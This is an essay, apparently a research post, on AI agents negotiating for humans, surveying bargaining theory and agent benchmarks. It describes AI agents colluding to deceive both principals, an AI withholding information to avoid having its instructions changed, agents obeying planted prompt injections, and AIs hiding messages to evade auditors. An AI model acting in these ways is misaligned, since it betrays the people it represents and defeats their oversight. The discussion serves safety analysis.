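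The usual remedy is to tie the agent's reward to the result. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a case in which this works perfectly. An agent that has enough money and doesn't mind risk buys the whole project from the principal for a fixed sum. It then keeps whatever the project earns, so it has every reason to do the work well. Humans could hardly sell a treaty to their AI representative this way, because the AI would own the galaxies and the humans would have to collect the payment from a superintelligence.

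Nobody can write complete instructions for a representative, though better ones would help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything and no court could check some of the facts. AI designers leave them too. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system spun in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which can produce far too many outputs for anyone to specify a reward for each.

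Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a mandate tells a representative to keep the Earth for humans, and the counterpart asks for the Sun. Any human negotiator would know that the Earth is worth little without sunlight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AIs to fill gaps as people do, by drawing on what a community takes for granted. But an AI that expects humans to rewrite its instructions may withhold information, such as a gap it has noticed, to keep its current instructions.

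### Two agents against both principals

When two agents negotiate, they can also agree to cheat both principals. Suppose two AIs arrange a joint project for two groups of people. The AIs discover that it will produce 100 units, but both report 80. Each group receives 40, and each AI secretly keeps 10. If one group becomes suspicious and asks the other what its AI reported, it gets the same false figure.

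The economist Jean Tirole studied a related arrangement inside companies, where a supervisor takes a bribe to hide what he knows about a worker. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for the information than the worker would pay to suppress it. In the example, an AI would want more than 10 to give up its own secret share, and more than 20 if its partner offered the other share to keep it quiet. But the two groups have lost only 20 in total, so paying an AI for the information would leave them no better off.

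In one ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 betrays only its own side, giving up China's government in exchange for a slightly larger share of space. In the other ending, both AIs deceive their owners, so neither side has anyone to warn it. A faithful representative such as Safer-4 protects its own principals from collusion, but it can still do great harm to people on the other side by bribing their agent.

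### Faithful agents and bad outcomes

Agents can also fail everyone they represent without betraying anyone. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games in which each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play against each other. They distinguish control, which concerns an agent and its own principal, from cooperation, which concerns the agents' relations with each other. For each, they measure both alignment and capability on a scale from 0 to 1.

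| | Alignment | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Control: one agent and its principal** | Do they rank the possible outcomes alike? | How close does the agent come to the best it could do, given what the others do? |
| **Cooperation: the agents together** | How similar are the agents' preferences? | How much of the loss from selfish play do the agents avoid? |

Each of the four measures can take any value regardless of the other three, so a perfect score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on any other.

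Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that must each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 2 if it has the beach road to itself. If both choose the same road, congestion cuts their scores to 3 each on the motorway or 0 each on the beach road. Suppose each car's scores match its passenger's preferences exactly. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If a coin toss decided which car took the motorway and which took the beach road, each would get 4 on average.

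The loss can be much larger. Suppose two faithful representatives must each decide whether to arm or disarm. The numbers are what their principals get.

| | Other disarms | Other arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Disarm** | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **Arm** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each representative ranks the outcomes just as its principals do, and each makes the best reply to the other. Both therefore arm, and each group gets 1 instead of the 99 it could have had. The loss of 98 is nearly the full difference between the best and worst results either group could get. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full difference, even with perfect control of both agents.

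This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the representatives could escape it if each could read the other's policy, as two FairBots do. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, that ability falls under cooperation, and work on making one AI faithful to one owner would not provide it.

Even agents that cooperate perfectly may choose a compromise their principals would not have chosen. Suppose two agents pick whichever treaty has the higher total score. One group values treaty X at 6 and treaty Y at 0, while another values X at 0 and Y at 4. X should win by 6 to 4, but if the first group's agent halves all its scores, Y wins by 4 to 3. That agent still counts as perfectly aligned because it ranks every outcome as its principals do, even though it understates how much they care.

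Sourbut and colleagues also tested their measures on randomly generated games. With three of the measures held at 0.9, principals did better as the fourth rose. Alignment was easier than capability to estimate from data. However, the method assumes the agents' payoffs are known, whereas the principals of a superintelligence would still be trying to find out its goals.

### How present AI negotiators perform

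In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turns five duties that human agents owe their principals under American law into SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test for AI models. Three count towards the main score: an agent must not accept terms worse than its principal's limit, must act only within its authority, and must keep its principal's secrets. Liu reports the other two, candour and diligence, separately.

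The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, including refund disputes, hospital bills and private sales. A simulated principal sets the worst offer the AI may accept and a better offer above which the AI can agree without asking permission. In 30% of the scenarios, the principal becomes more demanding partway through. The counterparty follows a fixed script and exploits whatever the AI reveals. An episode counts as a faithful success if the AI reaches an acceptable deal when one exists, walks away when none does, and breaches none of the three main duties.

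The 17 open-weight models Liu tested succeeded in 6% to 75% of episodes. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were made. Models that closed more deals were generally more faithful. But reaching a deal was poor evidence that a model had been faithful in that episode, because 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved a breach. In 29% of those, the principal still got terms better than the limit and would have had little reason to complain.

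Most models kept to their principal's limit but didn't keep it secret. One was offered a $140 credit on its client's internet bill. It asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and she got exactly $145. Another gave out its principal's passport number because the counterparty's message contained a fake compliance check. Models obeyed planted instructions like this in 5% to 57% of the episodes that included them.

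Liu tested none of the leading commercial models and turned off extended reasoning where a model offered it, so these rates probably understate what the best systems can do, and a superintelligence would not reveal a limit by accident.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested cooperation between pairs of models that shared a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, which each needed for private projects. The models exchanged up to five messages each, then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, neither earned anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, using only problems that each model could solve alone with full information.

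Pairs found the best joint result in 33% of rounds when their goals conflicted most, and in only about 70% when both sides could have had everything they wanted. Talking raised joint earnings in the high-conflict games from 18% to 63% of the maximum. But some models proposed a split and then ordered something else after their partner accepted. An AI judge found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds where pairs ordered too much.

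For one pairing, Yao and colleagues revealed both sides' projects from the start. The pair then ordered too much in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%, but found the best result no more often and abandoned agreements almost as often as before. Knowing a representative's goals is therefore not enough if it doesn't keep its promises, which is a point in favour of enforcers and binding programs.

The results also give some reason to doubt that similar AIs coordinate best. In the high-conflict games, Sonnet paired with GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the maximum, compared with 63.7% for two Sonnets and 68.2% for two GPT-5 minis. This is only weak evidence against Ruthenis's argument, which is about superintelligences that have all converged on the best way to reason.

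People may also get a worse result by keeping control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on moves people had drafted, and a delegate acted for them without letting them veto its moves, which makes the delegate closer to Burke's trustee. People could go without help on any turn. When asked which kind they would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate.

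Groups with access to the delegate did best, however, capturing 8.4 percentage points more of the maximum possible gain than groups without AI, which had captured 53.7% in an earlier study. The improvement was 0.6 points with the adviser and 2.6 with the coach. The delegate's gain isn't statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10), although the paper's abstract calls it significant. People changed 29% of the proposals they requested from the adviser, more often making the trades smaller than larger. They had only 60 seconds a turn and spent about ten waiting for the AI, which may have put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage.

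A bigger difference from treaty-making is that the delegate had an exact value for each chip. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents had to find out what people wanted. Employees each talked to a Claude model for about five minutes about their reading, and an agent then traded books for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they served, not because they traded badly. People's wishes for something like a galaxy would be harder to learn than their taste in books, because few people could say what those wishes are.

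None of these agents was known to be hiding a goal of its own from its principal. The experiments therefore measure carelessness, misunderstanding and poor coordination, all of which greater ability should reduce. They provide hardly any evidence about how often a superintelligence would betray its principals, and greater ability would make a betrayal harder to detect. Liu's finding about agreements seems the most likely to apply to superintelligences. If people can't tell from a reasonable-looking refund whether an agent represented them faithfully, they will find it much harder to tell from a treaty they can't fully understand.

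### Loyalty and fairness to the other side

Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people, according to an October 2026 *Financial Times* report summarised in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026). It reportedly wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. One idea is for users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and rules. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". A second summary, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models. Anthropic declined to comment.

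Fairness to the other side can conflict with loyalty. In Project Swap, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. Few people would mind that in an office book swap, but a representative would need its principals' permission to give up galaxies so that a paperclip maximizer could have a share.

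Among the book traders, ruthless agents did better than fair ones by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Colliander also describes how Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. Warmth may work on today's models because they learned from human conversation. A superintelligence that cared nothing for humans would have no such reason to respond to it.

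A duty not to lie is easier to combine with loyalty, because a counterpart will offer more in return for promises it can believe. The representative can stay honest and still refuse to reveal the worst terms its principals would accept.

A duty not to bribe the other side's agent is a harder case. It would have stopped Safer-4 from bargaining with DeepCent-2 for control of China's government, which would have benefited the Chinese people and left the Americans somewhat worse off. If two countries didn't know whose AI would be disloyal, both would have good reason to agree to such a rule in advance, but a country confident in its own AI would have less reason.

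### Disclosure and audit

Principals could require their representative to report every contact with a counterpart and every offer it makes or refuses. But a disloyal representative would leave things out, as DeepCent-2 did, so principals also need a record that the representative doesn't control, such as a channel that stores all messages for independent auditors.

Audits deter collusion better when they catch it more often. Suppose an AI gains 10 from a secret deal that goes unnoticed and loses 30 if auditors catch it. If they catch a fraction *q* of such deals, its expected gain from a deal is 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q* = 10 − 40*q*, so it does better by staying honest if *q* exceeds one quarter. If the AIs can hide their messages in ordinary text and auditors catch only 1% of deals, the penalty would have to exceed 990. Shutting an AI down might not be a large enough penalty, especially if its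 partner could restart it later.

Auditors could also stage negotiations in which they know the best available deal, as Liu does, and compare it with the deal the representative gets. This would reveal poor bargaining that the messages alone might not show. As with other tests, the representative must not be able to tell that it is being tested, and real negotiations between superintelligences might be very hard to imitate.

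Software limits are more dependable but cover less. In Liu's test of one model, a program that blocked unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't inspect messages, so the model kept revealing secrets. Another set of protective instructions reduced breaches but cut the share of episodes that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points. Principals could easily make a representative so cautious that it never agreed to anything.

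Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the AI acts on its own but delays each action so that its user can block it. They warn that people who feel they must check every action will lose the benefit of delegating. A veto window for a treaty would work much like ratification. Humans would still need an independent way to recognise a bad treaty before the window closed.

Project Swap suggests that AI agents may need certificates, as human brokers need licences, and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Such a test could catch a representative that misunderstood the people it speaks for, but one that meant to cheat them would probably understand them well enough to pass.

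## Whether a seat at the table brings bargaining strength

A representative that understood its principals perfectly and never cheated them could still win very little. How much it wins depends largely on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Suppose humans and a counterpart are dividing 100 units of resources, and a conflict between them would destroy 20. Suppose also that the counterpart would have a 95% chance of winning the conflict, and that the winner would take the remaining 80 units. On average, conflict would be worth 0.95 × 80 = 76 units to the counterpart and 0.05 × 80 = 4 to humans.

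Goldstein uses a model of this kind for war between AIs and humans. Fighting destroys something, so if both sides agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep the deal, some peaceful division is better for both. Here, any division that gives humans between 4 and 24 units is better for both sides than fighting. That range is 20 units wide, the same amount the conflict would destroy.

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution picks the point in this range that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that two rational parties would choose it. Here, the counterpart gets 86 and humans get 14. Each side gains 10, so the product is 100. A 90–10 split would give gains of 14 and 6, and a product of 84. If each additional unit is worth as much to a party as the last, Nash's rule gives each side half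 of what the agreement saves.

| | Counterpart and humans without a deal | Counterpart and humans under Nash's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans would win 5% of the time | 76, 4 | 86, 14 |
| Humans would never win | 80, 0 | 90, 10 |
| Humans would never win, and excluding them costs nothing | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The first is that no other possible agreement would help one side without hurting the other, and the second is that parties in identical positions get the same. The third is that removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement, and the fourth is that changing the scale used to measure a party's payoffs does not change it either. Because of this last condition, a party does not get more just because it needs more. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group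 Decision*, gives the example of the European Union negotiating a tariff with a country that wants to join. Doubling the Union's payoff from every possible agreement does not change the tariff. Likewise, humans would not get more galaxies just because every galaxy mattered twice as much to them.

Nash's 1950 model doesn't strictly cover war, because it assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent. Nash extended the model to situations where threats matter in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and those threats determine the disagreement point.

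### Who makes the last offer

Nash also assumed that both parties bargain equally well. Without that assumption, humans could do much worse or much better. Suppose humans could never win a conflict, so they would accept any deal, while the counterpart would accept any deal that gives it at least 80. If the counterpart makes a single final offer, it keeps practically everything, because humans get nothing by refusing. If humans make the final offer, they can offer the counterpart 80 and keep the remaining 20.

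*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) studies a less one-sided procedure in which the parties take turns making offers. If they are equally patient and the pause between offers is very short, they share the surplus equally, as under Nash's rule. A more patient party gets more. Humans would get a quarter of the 20 units, or 5, if delay hurt them three times as much as it hurt the counterpart.

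The result changes again if either side can choose conflict at any point in the talks. Suppose nobody can use the 100 units until the talks end, and a party that refuses an offer can leave and fight. Without the option of fighting, two equally patient parties would get 50 each. The counterpart can get 80 by fighting, so humans have to give it 80, but they keep the other 20. They do better than under Nash's rule because the counterpart gets just enough to keep it from leaving. But a counterpart that already used most of the resources during the talks would be in a stronger position. And if a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, Binmore and colleagues report that there are several equilibria, which differ in whether the other party believes a threat that an offer is final.

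Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of Nash's rule for parties with unequal bargaining power. If humans had a tenth of the total weight, they would get 2 of the 20 units. A skilled representative could raise humans' weight, but even with all the weight, humans would get at most 20 units.

### What humans add to a group of AIs

If there are several AIs, they may be able to make a deal without humans. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, is a way to divide what a group produces according to what each member contributes. If the parties join the group one at a time, each adds some amount when it joins. A party's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining. A party receives 10 if it adds 10 to every group, and nothing if it adds nothing to any group.

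What a party contributes usually depends on who else is in the group. Suppose two AIs can each produce 40 units alone and 80 together. Humans own a chip factory that produces nothing by itself but adds 12 units to any group that includes an AI. Humans join first in a third of the possible orders, when they add nothing, and add 12 in the rest, so their average contribution, or Shapley value, is 8. If the two AIs merged before the talks, humans would join first half the time and their value would fall to 6. If the AIs instead bid against each other for the factory, humans could get nearly all 12. Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligences would behave as a single agent therefore matters even if humans have a representative.

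The Shapley value also depends on what we assume humans would do if they were left out of the agreement. In the conflict that humans could never win, the counterpart gets 80 if humans fight and 100 if they stand aside. If we assume humans would fight, they add 20 by making peace, and their Shapley value is 10, the same as they get under Nash's rule. If we assume they would stand aside, they add nothing and receive nothing.

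### The price of caution

Cautious parties tend to get worse terms. Suppose one party's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, so that 100 units are worth only twice as much to it as 25. It would accept a certain 25 units instead of a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Now suppose it must divide 100 units with a risk-neutral party, which cares only about the average result, and both get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule gives the cautious party the share *x* that maximises √*x* × (100 − *x*), which is 33, and the other party gets 67. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the same caution makes the candidate country accept a tariff of a third instead of a half. In general, a party gains under Nash's rule when its opponent becomes more cautious.

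In the AI Futures Project's account, Elara-3 accepted only a quarter of space partly because it is averse to risk. Its rivals know this and ask for more than their strength would justify. They are less cautious because they expect the United States to overtake them eventually and value control of whole galaxies enough to risk destruction.

But this kind of caution explains only a small part of the result. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of space and that the rivals had a 10% chance of winning, as they themselves estimated. If both sides were risk-neutral, Nash's rule would give Elara-3's side 82% of space. If Elara-3 instead valued space at the square root of its amount, its side would still get about 78%.

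The rest has to come from the death and destruction on Earth, which Elara-3 also wants to avoid. For Nash's rule to give a risk-neutral Elara-3 only 25% of space, humans would have to consider the war's harm an additional loss worth 114% of space. People might well feel that way about a war that could kill billions. But then the rivals' strength comes mostly from the harm they could do, since they had little chance of winning.

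Humans could get better terms by appointing a representative less cautious than they are. In the simple division of 100 units, a risk-neutral representative would get them 50 instead of 33. But it would also take gambles with their lives that humans themselves would refuse. Caution can also help in bargaining. When a treaty might fail and leave humans worse off than no treaty, a cautious party may need better terms before it will sign, and sometimes it gets them.

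### Where human strength might come from

When the first superintelligences start bargaining, humans may still control most of the world's chip factories and power stations. These assets give humans bargaining strength only if they are hard to take. If a counterpart could seize a factory worth 30 units at a loss of 5, an agreement would avoid that loss, and humans would get half of the 5 units saved, or 2.5, under Nash's rule.

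A superintelligence might also gain more from leaving humans alive and working than from robbing them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that under "surprisingly weak conditions" an acquisitive superintelligence would not take everything. The argument draws on older economic ideas about rulers and bandits. Rulers who compete for subjects have to treat them better, a ruler with a stake in everything its subjects produce loses by ruining them, and a party that trades on credit gets paid only if its partners can still produce.

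All three ideas assume that humans can produce something a superintelligence wants. An AI that was better than humans at every job might still hire them to maintain its servers, because its computing time could be worth more spent on its main project. But it could also build more machines to do the maintenance. Humans would keep their jobs only while employing them cost less than building and running those machines, which might not be long.

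In these models, humans get a better deal if they can do more damage. When both sides are risk-neutral, Nash's rule gives humans 50 units plus half the difference between what they and the counterpart would get from conflict. Humans therefore get half a unit more for each extra unit the counterpart would lose, even if they would gain nothing by destroying it. If they could destroy 40 units in a war they were certain to lose, they would get 20 instead of 10.

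However, a much stronger party loses less by fighting, which is why Goldstein leaves very unequal conflicts out of his model. If humans could destroy only a tenth of one of the 100 units, Nash's rule would give them a twentieth of a unit, or one part in 2,000 of the total. If the 100 units were all the reachable galaxies, that share would be enormous by present standards. I would not rely on it, because the same rule would give humans nothing if a superintelligence found a way to remove them without any loss.

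Humans can also help AIs that distrust each other. Suppose a treaty between two AIs is worth 30 units but needs human inspectors, because neither AI trusts the other's machines. The treaty is worth nothing if any of the three parties is missing, so the Shapley value gives each party 10. The inspectors in the AI Futures Project's scenario are in this position until Consensus-1 takes over, but few of them know they are also protecting a division of space, so they can't ask for a share of it.

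A more durable source of strength is that humans may want things a counterpart hardly values. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him, for a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him. Jack values what he gives up at 4 and what he gets at 9.

The Earth could play the same part in a deal with a superintelligence. Suppose humans value the Earth at 60 and the rest of space at 40, while a counterpart values them at 1 and 99. The counterpart could get 80 by fighting a war that humans could never win. Under Nash's rule, humans get the whole Earth and the counterpart gets everything else, so humans get 60% of what they want while the counterpart gives up only 1% of what it wants. But if the counterpart could get more than 99 by fighting, it would rather fight than leave humans the whole Earth.

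A counterpart that cared a little about humans might leave them the Earth without any bargaining. If human survival were worth 2 units to it and the Earth only 1, sparing them would be its best choice. Its concern would also make war less attractive, which would raise the human share in the original division from 10 to 11. But a counterpart that cared about humans in some distorted way might spare them in a form they would hate. A representative could at least tell it what humans wanted.

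### What the representative adds

If nobody can believe the humans' promises, no deal is possible and both sides stay at the disagreement point. A representative whose promises are credible raises the human share from 4 to 14 if humans would win 5% of the time, and from 0 to 10 if they would never win. The gain in both cases is 10, half of what the conflict would have destroyed. If excluding humans would destroy nothing, the representative adds nothing. Credible promises let the parties reach a surplus that already exists, but they don't give humans any new threat.

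A representative might also prevent a war by correcting its principals' beliefs. Two sides may fight because they disagree about their chances of winning, as in Fearon's example of Russia and Japan. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would be especially likely to disagree because they have never fought each other, AI abilities are hard to measure, and many people may assume AIs will always be docile. If people believed they would win 35% of the time, they would refuse anything below 28 units, while a counterpart that put their chance at 5% would offer at most 24. An honest representative could tell them that the counterpart was right, but a disloyal one could use the same argument to make them give up a strong position.

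An aligned superintelligence would bring its own abilities as well as credible promises. If it raised the humans' chance of winning from 5% to 45%, conflict would be worth 36 units to them and 44 to the counterpart, and Nash's rule would give the humans 46 units instead of 14. That gain of 32 is more than three times what they get from being able to make a deal at all. But the gain comes from the AI's power, so humans wouldn't get it by appointing a weak AI that was good only at talking.

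### Paying for threats

If bargaining rewards the ability to do harm, every party has a reason to acquire that ability. Suppose the counterpart in the first example could also destroy things on Earth that humans value at 20 units, though it would gain nothing by doing so. The humans' disagreement point falls from 4 to −16, so Nash's rule cuts their share from 14 to 4 and gives the other 10 units to the counterpart.

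One reply is that superintelligences would foresee the arms race and agree at once to its likely result, without building any weapons. This would avoid the waste, but the more dangerous party would still win concessions. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 do build the weapons, partly so that they can settle for a deal if a takeover looks unlikely. By agreeing to their terms, Elara-3 gives any AI that learns of the deal a reason to copy them.

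A representative could refuse to give in to extortion, but it would have to tell extortion from ordinary bargaining, in which each side also says what it will do if it doesn't get its way. A common test is whether the other party would still do the harmful thing if it knew that nobody would ever give in. A seller who won't hand over a house for half its value is bargaining, because he is better off keeping the house anyway. A party that threatens to burn down someone else's house, at some risk to itself, is practicing extortion. Extortion is unprofitable against someone who is known never to give in, so a representative might rarely face it if others could read its policy.

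By this test, Agent-4 and Deep-2 were partly bargaining and partly extorting. They might have attempted a takeover even with no hope of winning concessions, because they expected to become irrelevant otherwise. But a 10% chance of winning was worth at most 10% of space to them, and they got 75%. A representative that conceded only what its rivals could expect to gain by fighting would have offered them a little more than 10%. If the rivals had already committed themselves to fight for 75%, that offer would have meant war, and Elara-3 didn't take the risk. It told American leaders that dismissing such threats might normally be rational, but that these AIs lacked a human fear of retaliation.

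The same test can count against humans. If they could never win a conflict and would resist only to win a concession, their threat to destroy 20 units would also be extortion. A counterpart that never gave in to extortion would then take all 100 units, whereas Nash's rule would have given humans 10. Humans could answer that they would resist an invasion whether or not they gained from it, as many people have done. If that were true and the counterpart could verify it, the destruction would be a real loss that the counterpart should expect from invading.

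The two sides might also disagree about who is threatening whom. Suppose humans now hold 30 of the 100 units but could win a war only 5% of the time. If the 30 units are rightfully theirs, the counterpart is extorting them by threatening war to get some of them, and a rule against giving in to extortion would let humans keep all 30. If each side owns only what it can defend, the threat of war is part of the negotiation, and humans get 14 under Nash's rule. Game theory can't be used to determine which starting point is right. Humans would do much better if superintelligences respected existing property, but the two sides would have to reach that understanding while humans still had some.

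## Equal ability and timing

The less other AIs need from humans, the less a representative has to bargain with, so it matters when the representative arrives. It also needs enough ability to use what humans still have, and how much is enough depends on which part of the job it is doing.

Being verified takes the least ability, because the counterpart does the verifying. A small, simple representative may be easier to interpret than a highly capable one. But it has to keep to its policy when somebody tries to trick it. Some of the models Liu tested often obeyed instructions planted in messages, and a promise would be of little use to a counterpart if a third AI could cancel it with a fake compliance notice.

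How capable a representative must be to verify a counterpart depends on whether the counterpart helps. A counterpart that wants to be believed can put its promise in a form that a weaker AI can check, such as a proof for the small checking program in Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock. If the counterpart has hidden a trap in a jointly designed enforcer, it will make the design hard to check, and the representative then has to be nearly as good at finding traps as the counterpart is at hiding them. Engels and colleagues' estimates for catching backdoors in code suggest that even a chain of overseers would usually fail across a large gap in ability.

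Missing a trap could lose humans everything, whereas a worse bargain would lose them only part of their share, as long as their representative knows what their assets are worth. Under Nash's rule, humans got 14 of the 100 units when they had a 5% chance of winning a war, and they would have fought rather than accept less than 4. A much better bargainer might push them down almost to 4, which would lose them nearly 10 units. But if their representative sold the chip factories without foreseeing how badly humans would need them, they could end up with less than 4.

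### Bargaining between unequal models

Experiments with current models give some idea of how much a weaker negotiator loses. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), pairs of language models haggled as buyer and seller over the prices of real consumer products. Different models got significantly different results for their users, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real owners and real goods. A Claude model interviewed each of 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without asking for approval. In two of the market's four runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

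People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic controlled for higher asking prices, so people probably couldn't have made up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain harder.

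The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. After seeing the results of all four runs, 17 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other preferred the Opus results, and 11 preferred the Haiku results. Chance alone would often produce such a split.

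Losing about an eighth of the price is far from total defeat, but an office market protects weak agents in ways that a treaty negotiation might not. An agent in the market could look for another trader, and everyone has a rough idea of what a used bike costs. Negotiators dividing up galaxies would have no known market price to guide them.

### Copying a misaligned AI's strategy

Bargaining is only one way to gain influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers the idea that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, humans with similar resources can use a similar one to gain as much "flexible influence", or influence that is useful for many different goals. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as Hex can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it. If humans controlled 99% of all resources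 and a misaligned AI controlled 1%, the humans could divide into 99 groups with the same resources as the AI, copy what it does, and expect to end up with 99% of the influence.

The assumption fails if humans can't align their own AIs, because the misaligned AI can then do thinking that humans can't copy. It can also fail because many people care less about the distant future than a misaligned AI does. If humans start with half of everything and use up a fifth of their half on present wants, their long-run share falls from 50% to 44%. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss. He also worries that people will hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

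Wei Dai's main objection, in the comments on Christiano's post, is that a corrigible AI will respect some human mistakes. For example, people might reject a good strategy because it is too subtle for them to understand, and then they can't copy it, however able their AI is. Christiano replied that he didn't have in mind an AI that takes orders like "Start a car company". People could ask it to acquire influence and keep that influence under their control, and let it work out how.

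Dai thought this stretched the idea of corrigibility. Christiano had earlier described corrigible AIs with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected him of claiming that the same AI would be easier to trust because its aims were narrow and more competitive because its aims were broad. Christiano answered that the narrow examples belonged to one step of training, and that the AI people actually used would learn from an even smarter one. In Burke's terms, Christiano wants a trustee, while Dai doubts that people can safely correct an AI more independent than a delegate.

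Dai also pointed out that copying a strategy doesn't help when it works only for whoever uses it first. If an AI in a commitment race copies its rival's demand for 60% of the galaxies, the result is war. Equal influence also doesn't make the two sides equally safe, since a misaligned AI can threaten to kill people, while humans may have nothing comparable to threaten in return.

### What alignment costs

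Keeping an AI aligned takes computing power that could have gone into making it more capable. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain spends 3% of its computing power on safety, and Elaris Labs eventually spends 20%. If research speed were proportional to the computing power left over, Elaris would work at 80/97, or 82%, of OpenBrain's speed and fall about two months behind over a year.

Elaris could cancel that disadvantage with 21% more computing power. Real developers differ by much more than that. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

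A small disadvantage that never ends can do more damage. Suppose an aligned AI and a misaligned one start with equal resources. The misaligned AI doubles its resources every year, while the aligned one multiplies its own by 1.9 because it has to keep checking that humans can still correct it. The aligned AI has 37% of the total after ten years and about 7% after fifty. An enforced division of resources would protect its share, so a slower-growing AI has a strong reason to want an early treaty.

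An AI that obeys the law and tells the truth is also at a disadvantage, because it can't use two of Agent-4's strategies in the scenario. Agent-4 helps criminals and terrorists so that desperate governments will turn to it for protection, and it spreads propaganda through tens of thousands of disguised bots.

The aligned side's main advantage is that people will help it. A trusted AI doesn't have to steal computers or hide its research. When Elara-3 begins to look trustworthy, the President makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris. More than 300,000 automated researchers then work on improving Elara-3, and the United States narrowly regains the lead within weeks. But any AI that seems aligned can get the same help. Deep-2 has the Chinese government's trust and uses it to gain control of much of the country's military technology.

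### When two months is a long time

If an AI is two months behind its counterpart, the gap in ability depends on how fast ability is growing. If ability doubles every four months, the counterpart is about 1.4 times as able (2^(2/4)). If ability doubles every month, the counterpart is four times as able.

| Lag | Gap if ability doubles every four months | Gap if ability doubles every month |
| --- | --- | --- |
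| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |

"Ability" here has to mean something measurable, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete. An AI with four times the measured ability won't necessarily get four times as much from a negotiation.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far models with downloadable weights lag behind proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that a publicly available proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private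 models.

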